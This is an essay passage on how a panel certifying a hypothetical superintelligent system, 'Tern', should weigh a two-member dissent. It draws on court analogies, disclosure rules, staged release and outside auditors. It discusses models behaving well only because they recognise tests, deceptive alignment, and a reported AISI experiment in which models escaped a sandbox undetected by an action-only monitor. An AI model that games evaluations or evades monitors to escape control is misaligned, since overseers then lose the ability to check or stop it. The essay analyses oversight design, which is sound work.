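By this argument, the seven members should be less sure about Tern once they know that two equally informed colleagues disagree. Some philosophers object that a person with good evidence doesn't need to consider how many people agree, and that the dissenter's opinion should be discounted equally, so the two discounts cancel out. Stein accepts that a person can ignore a dissenter, but only if the evidence always appears when the belief is true and never when it is false. The Tern tests would fail that standard if the dissenters are right, since an uncontrollable system that behaved well in tests would also have produced 10,000 clean runs.

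Stein also cares about the majority's reasons. Suppose twelve jurors agree that a man robbed a bank, but six believe a passer-by and think the cashier is unreliable, while the other six think the reverse. Stein thinks this unanimous verdict is weaker than a 10–2 vote in which the ten all believe the same witness. The seven members in the majority should therefore explain their votes as fully as the two dissenters do.

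It is less clear what Stein's view implies for a 7–2 vote. On a court of nine, he would treat a 5–4 ruling about a fact as more open to reconsideration than one with six or more votes, and seven is comfortably above that threshold. But he also thinks that one dissent among three appeal judges creates a reasonable doubt in a criminal case, while two doubtful jurors out of twelve arguably do not. Two panel members out of nine (22%) fall between the two jurors (17%) and the lone judge (33%). The answer seems to depend on how much proof the law requires. If certification only required that Tern was more likely safe than not, seven votes would be plenty. If the law adopted the usual starting point of a safety case, that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, two well-argued objections might block certification.

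Stein adds that people who disagree with a peer about a fact should compare the harm from each possible mistake and choose the less harmful course. They shouldn't weight the harms by their own estimate of who is right, because that is what's in dispute. For Tern, this would give every qualified dissenter a veto, since losing control of a superintelligent system would be far worse than doing without one. That seems too strong, because a member could block any powerful system by imagining a terrible enough outcome. It would be better for a dissent to include a testable prediction, so that the panel can run the experiment instead of arguing about whom to trust.

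### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

In another of Stein's examples, two surgeons disagree about how to operate. Stein would let each follow their own judgment, because patients could soon choose between them by their results. Courts learn in a similar way, though much more slowly. Harlan's position on segregation took 58 years to prevail, but there were still courts to adopt it and people who could benefit. If Tern escaped human control, there might be no later chance to act on a dissent that proved correct.

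The dissenters would also be less secure than judges, because even a single long term wouldn't protect a scientist who needed another job afterwards.

Publishing the dissent would also be harder. To support the 96% figure, the dissenters would want to quote the test scenarios and the passages in which the model identified what gave each test away. Companies could then end up training later models on this material. One of the studies reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* suggests that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being in one. Publishing the scenarios could therefore make the next panel's tests less informative. Other evidence might reveal how the company trained the model or help someone build a weapon.

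Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who withhold evidence say that it exists, explain its part in the argument, and where possible show it to trusted outside reviewers. The dissenters could follow the same advice, publishing the 96%, their reasoning and the proposed experiment but leaving out the scenarios. Neither the company nor the majority should decide what to cut, and the same rule should apply to both opinions. Otherwise the majority could quote the reassuring transcripts while the alarming ones stayed secret.

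### Acting before release

If a mistake might be irreversible, the dissent has to have its effect after the ruling but before the company acts on it. The law could keep a certification from taking effect until the panel had published both the dissent and the majority's answer to it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that would suit such an answer. Decision-makers explain any lack of consensus with outside sources, and record what they don't understand and whether it matters. The Tern majority might have to write, "We don't know whether suspicion changes this model's behaviour, and this doesn't matter because..." Some members might find that they had no reason to give. So far the method has had only two trials, one of them about a fictional robotics company, and its designers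 haven't yet used their tests of understanding on anyone.

A waiting period would give outsiders time to check both opinions. The DeepMind review is a rough guide to how long that takes. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months, and completed only one round of criticism. Six full-time reviewers could have finished in about three weeks, but the company would then need time to reply and the reviewers to respond. Ninety days might be enough for a case of that size, but Tern's safety case would presumably be longer, and the 2,000 extra runs would need to fit into the same period.

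The panel could also certify Tern in stages. The company might first build a version slightly more capable than the one it had tested, then return for another vote before each further step. This would work well against ordinary engineering mistakes but would do less about the dissenters' worry, because a suspicious model might treat each stage as another test. A system that behaved well for 10,000 runs in order to pass could probably do the same throughout a six-month trial. The stages would be more useful if the company had to carry out the dissenters' experiment, with an agreed result, before each new stage.

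Under the last design, a warning sign named in the dissent would automatically suspend the certification until the panel voted again, so the dissenters wouldn't have to persuade an official to look. But somebody has to notice the sign, and AISI's results suggest that noticing is getting harder. In one experiment reported by 凤凰网, AISI told models to try to escape a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for models tested earlier.

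AISI tested the model under conditions unusually favourable to escape, with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Even so, if each attempt had a 45% chance of succeeding unnoticed, three attempts in a row would all succeed unnoticed about 9% of the time, and one undetected escape might be enough. The panel could treat a weak monitor as a warning sign in its own right. Inspectors would regularly stage fake incidents, and the certification would lapse if the monitor missed more than an agreed share. None of this helps if the system can no longer be shut down, because suspending its certification would not stop it.

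### The promised outside auditors

Some of the evidence for such a panel could come from auditors that American companies have promised to hire. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House announced on 3 December 2026 that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance with their accord with the administration by the same date.

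These auditors would not be a certifying panel. Reuters mentions no requirement that they approve a system before a company builds it or publish their findings. An auditor working alone also has no colleagues to outvote it, but it can still disagree with its client. The standard way for financial auditors to do this is a *qualified opinion*, which approves a company's accounts except for one named problem. A safety auditor could similarly report that a company's controls worked, except that nobody could tell whether the model had recognised the tests. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor might replace one that wrote such opinions too often, much as a government can decline to renominate a judge.

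Auditors could be most useful to a panel before it votes. If an auditor had confirmed that the model suspected it was being tested in 9,600 runs, the two sides would at least start from the same number. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, wants AI safety cases to borrow more from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and works through a case about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. An auditor with no stake in the result could check each piece of evidence in such a case.

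### Delay, motives and the consensus condition

If Tern would do a great deal of good, waiting ninety days would mean losing about a quarter of a year of its benefits. Suppose a disaster would do as much harm as 1,000 years of those benefits would do good. The wait would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of preventing the disaster. If the disaster were only as bad as losing ten years of benefits, the chance would have to be above 1 in 40. This assumes that nobody else builds a similar system in the meantime. If a less careful developer in a country without a ban were a few weeks behind, the delay could increase the danger.

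Critics could also say that the right to dissent rewards people who want attention, or whose sponsors want a particular result. They could point to the Tern dissenter who has money from a rival company. By Stein's reasoning, a dissent counts as evidence only if it is honest. But the seven may have motives too, since any of them might hope to work for the company, so all nine should declare their interests. The panel could also require every dissenter to name a finding that would change their mind. Someone who mainly wants publicity will find it easier to write "this is reckless" than "I will withdraw this if 2,000 more runs come back clean". The central argument about Tern doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because the 9,600 runs are in the company's own logs.

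The consensus condition creates a more awkward problem. The Statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus, so an opponent of Tern could argue in court that a 7–2 vote proves there isn't one. If the court agreed, any two panel members could keep the prohibition in place by publishing a dissent. The company would then try to keep likely dissenters off the panel while its opponents tried to get them on, and the majority would have a strong reason to press a doubtful colleague to stay quiet.

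To avoid this, the law could specify in advance how many dissenting votes a broad consensus allows. It could also have the panel rule only on safety and have an independent body survey the wider field for consensus during the waiting period, after researchers had read both opinions. Hiding the dissent would also remove the awkwardness, but only by letting the public believe the panel had agreed.
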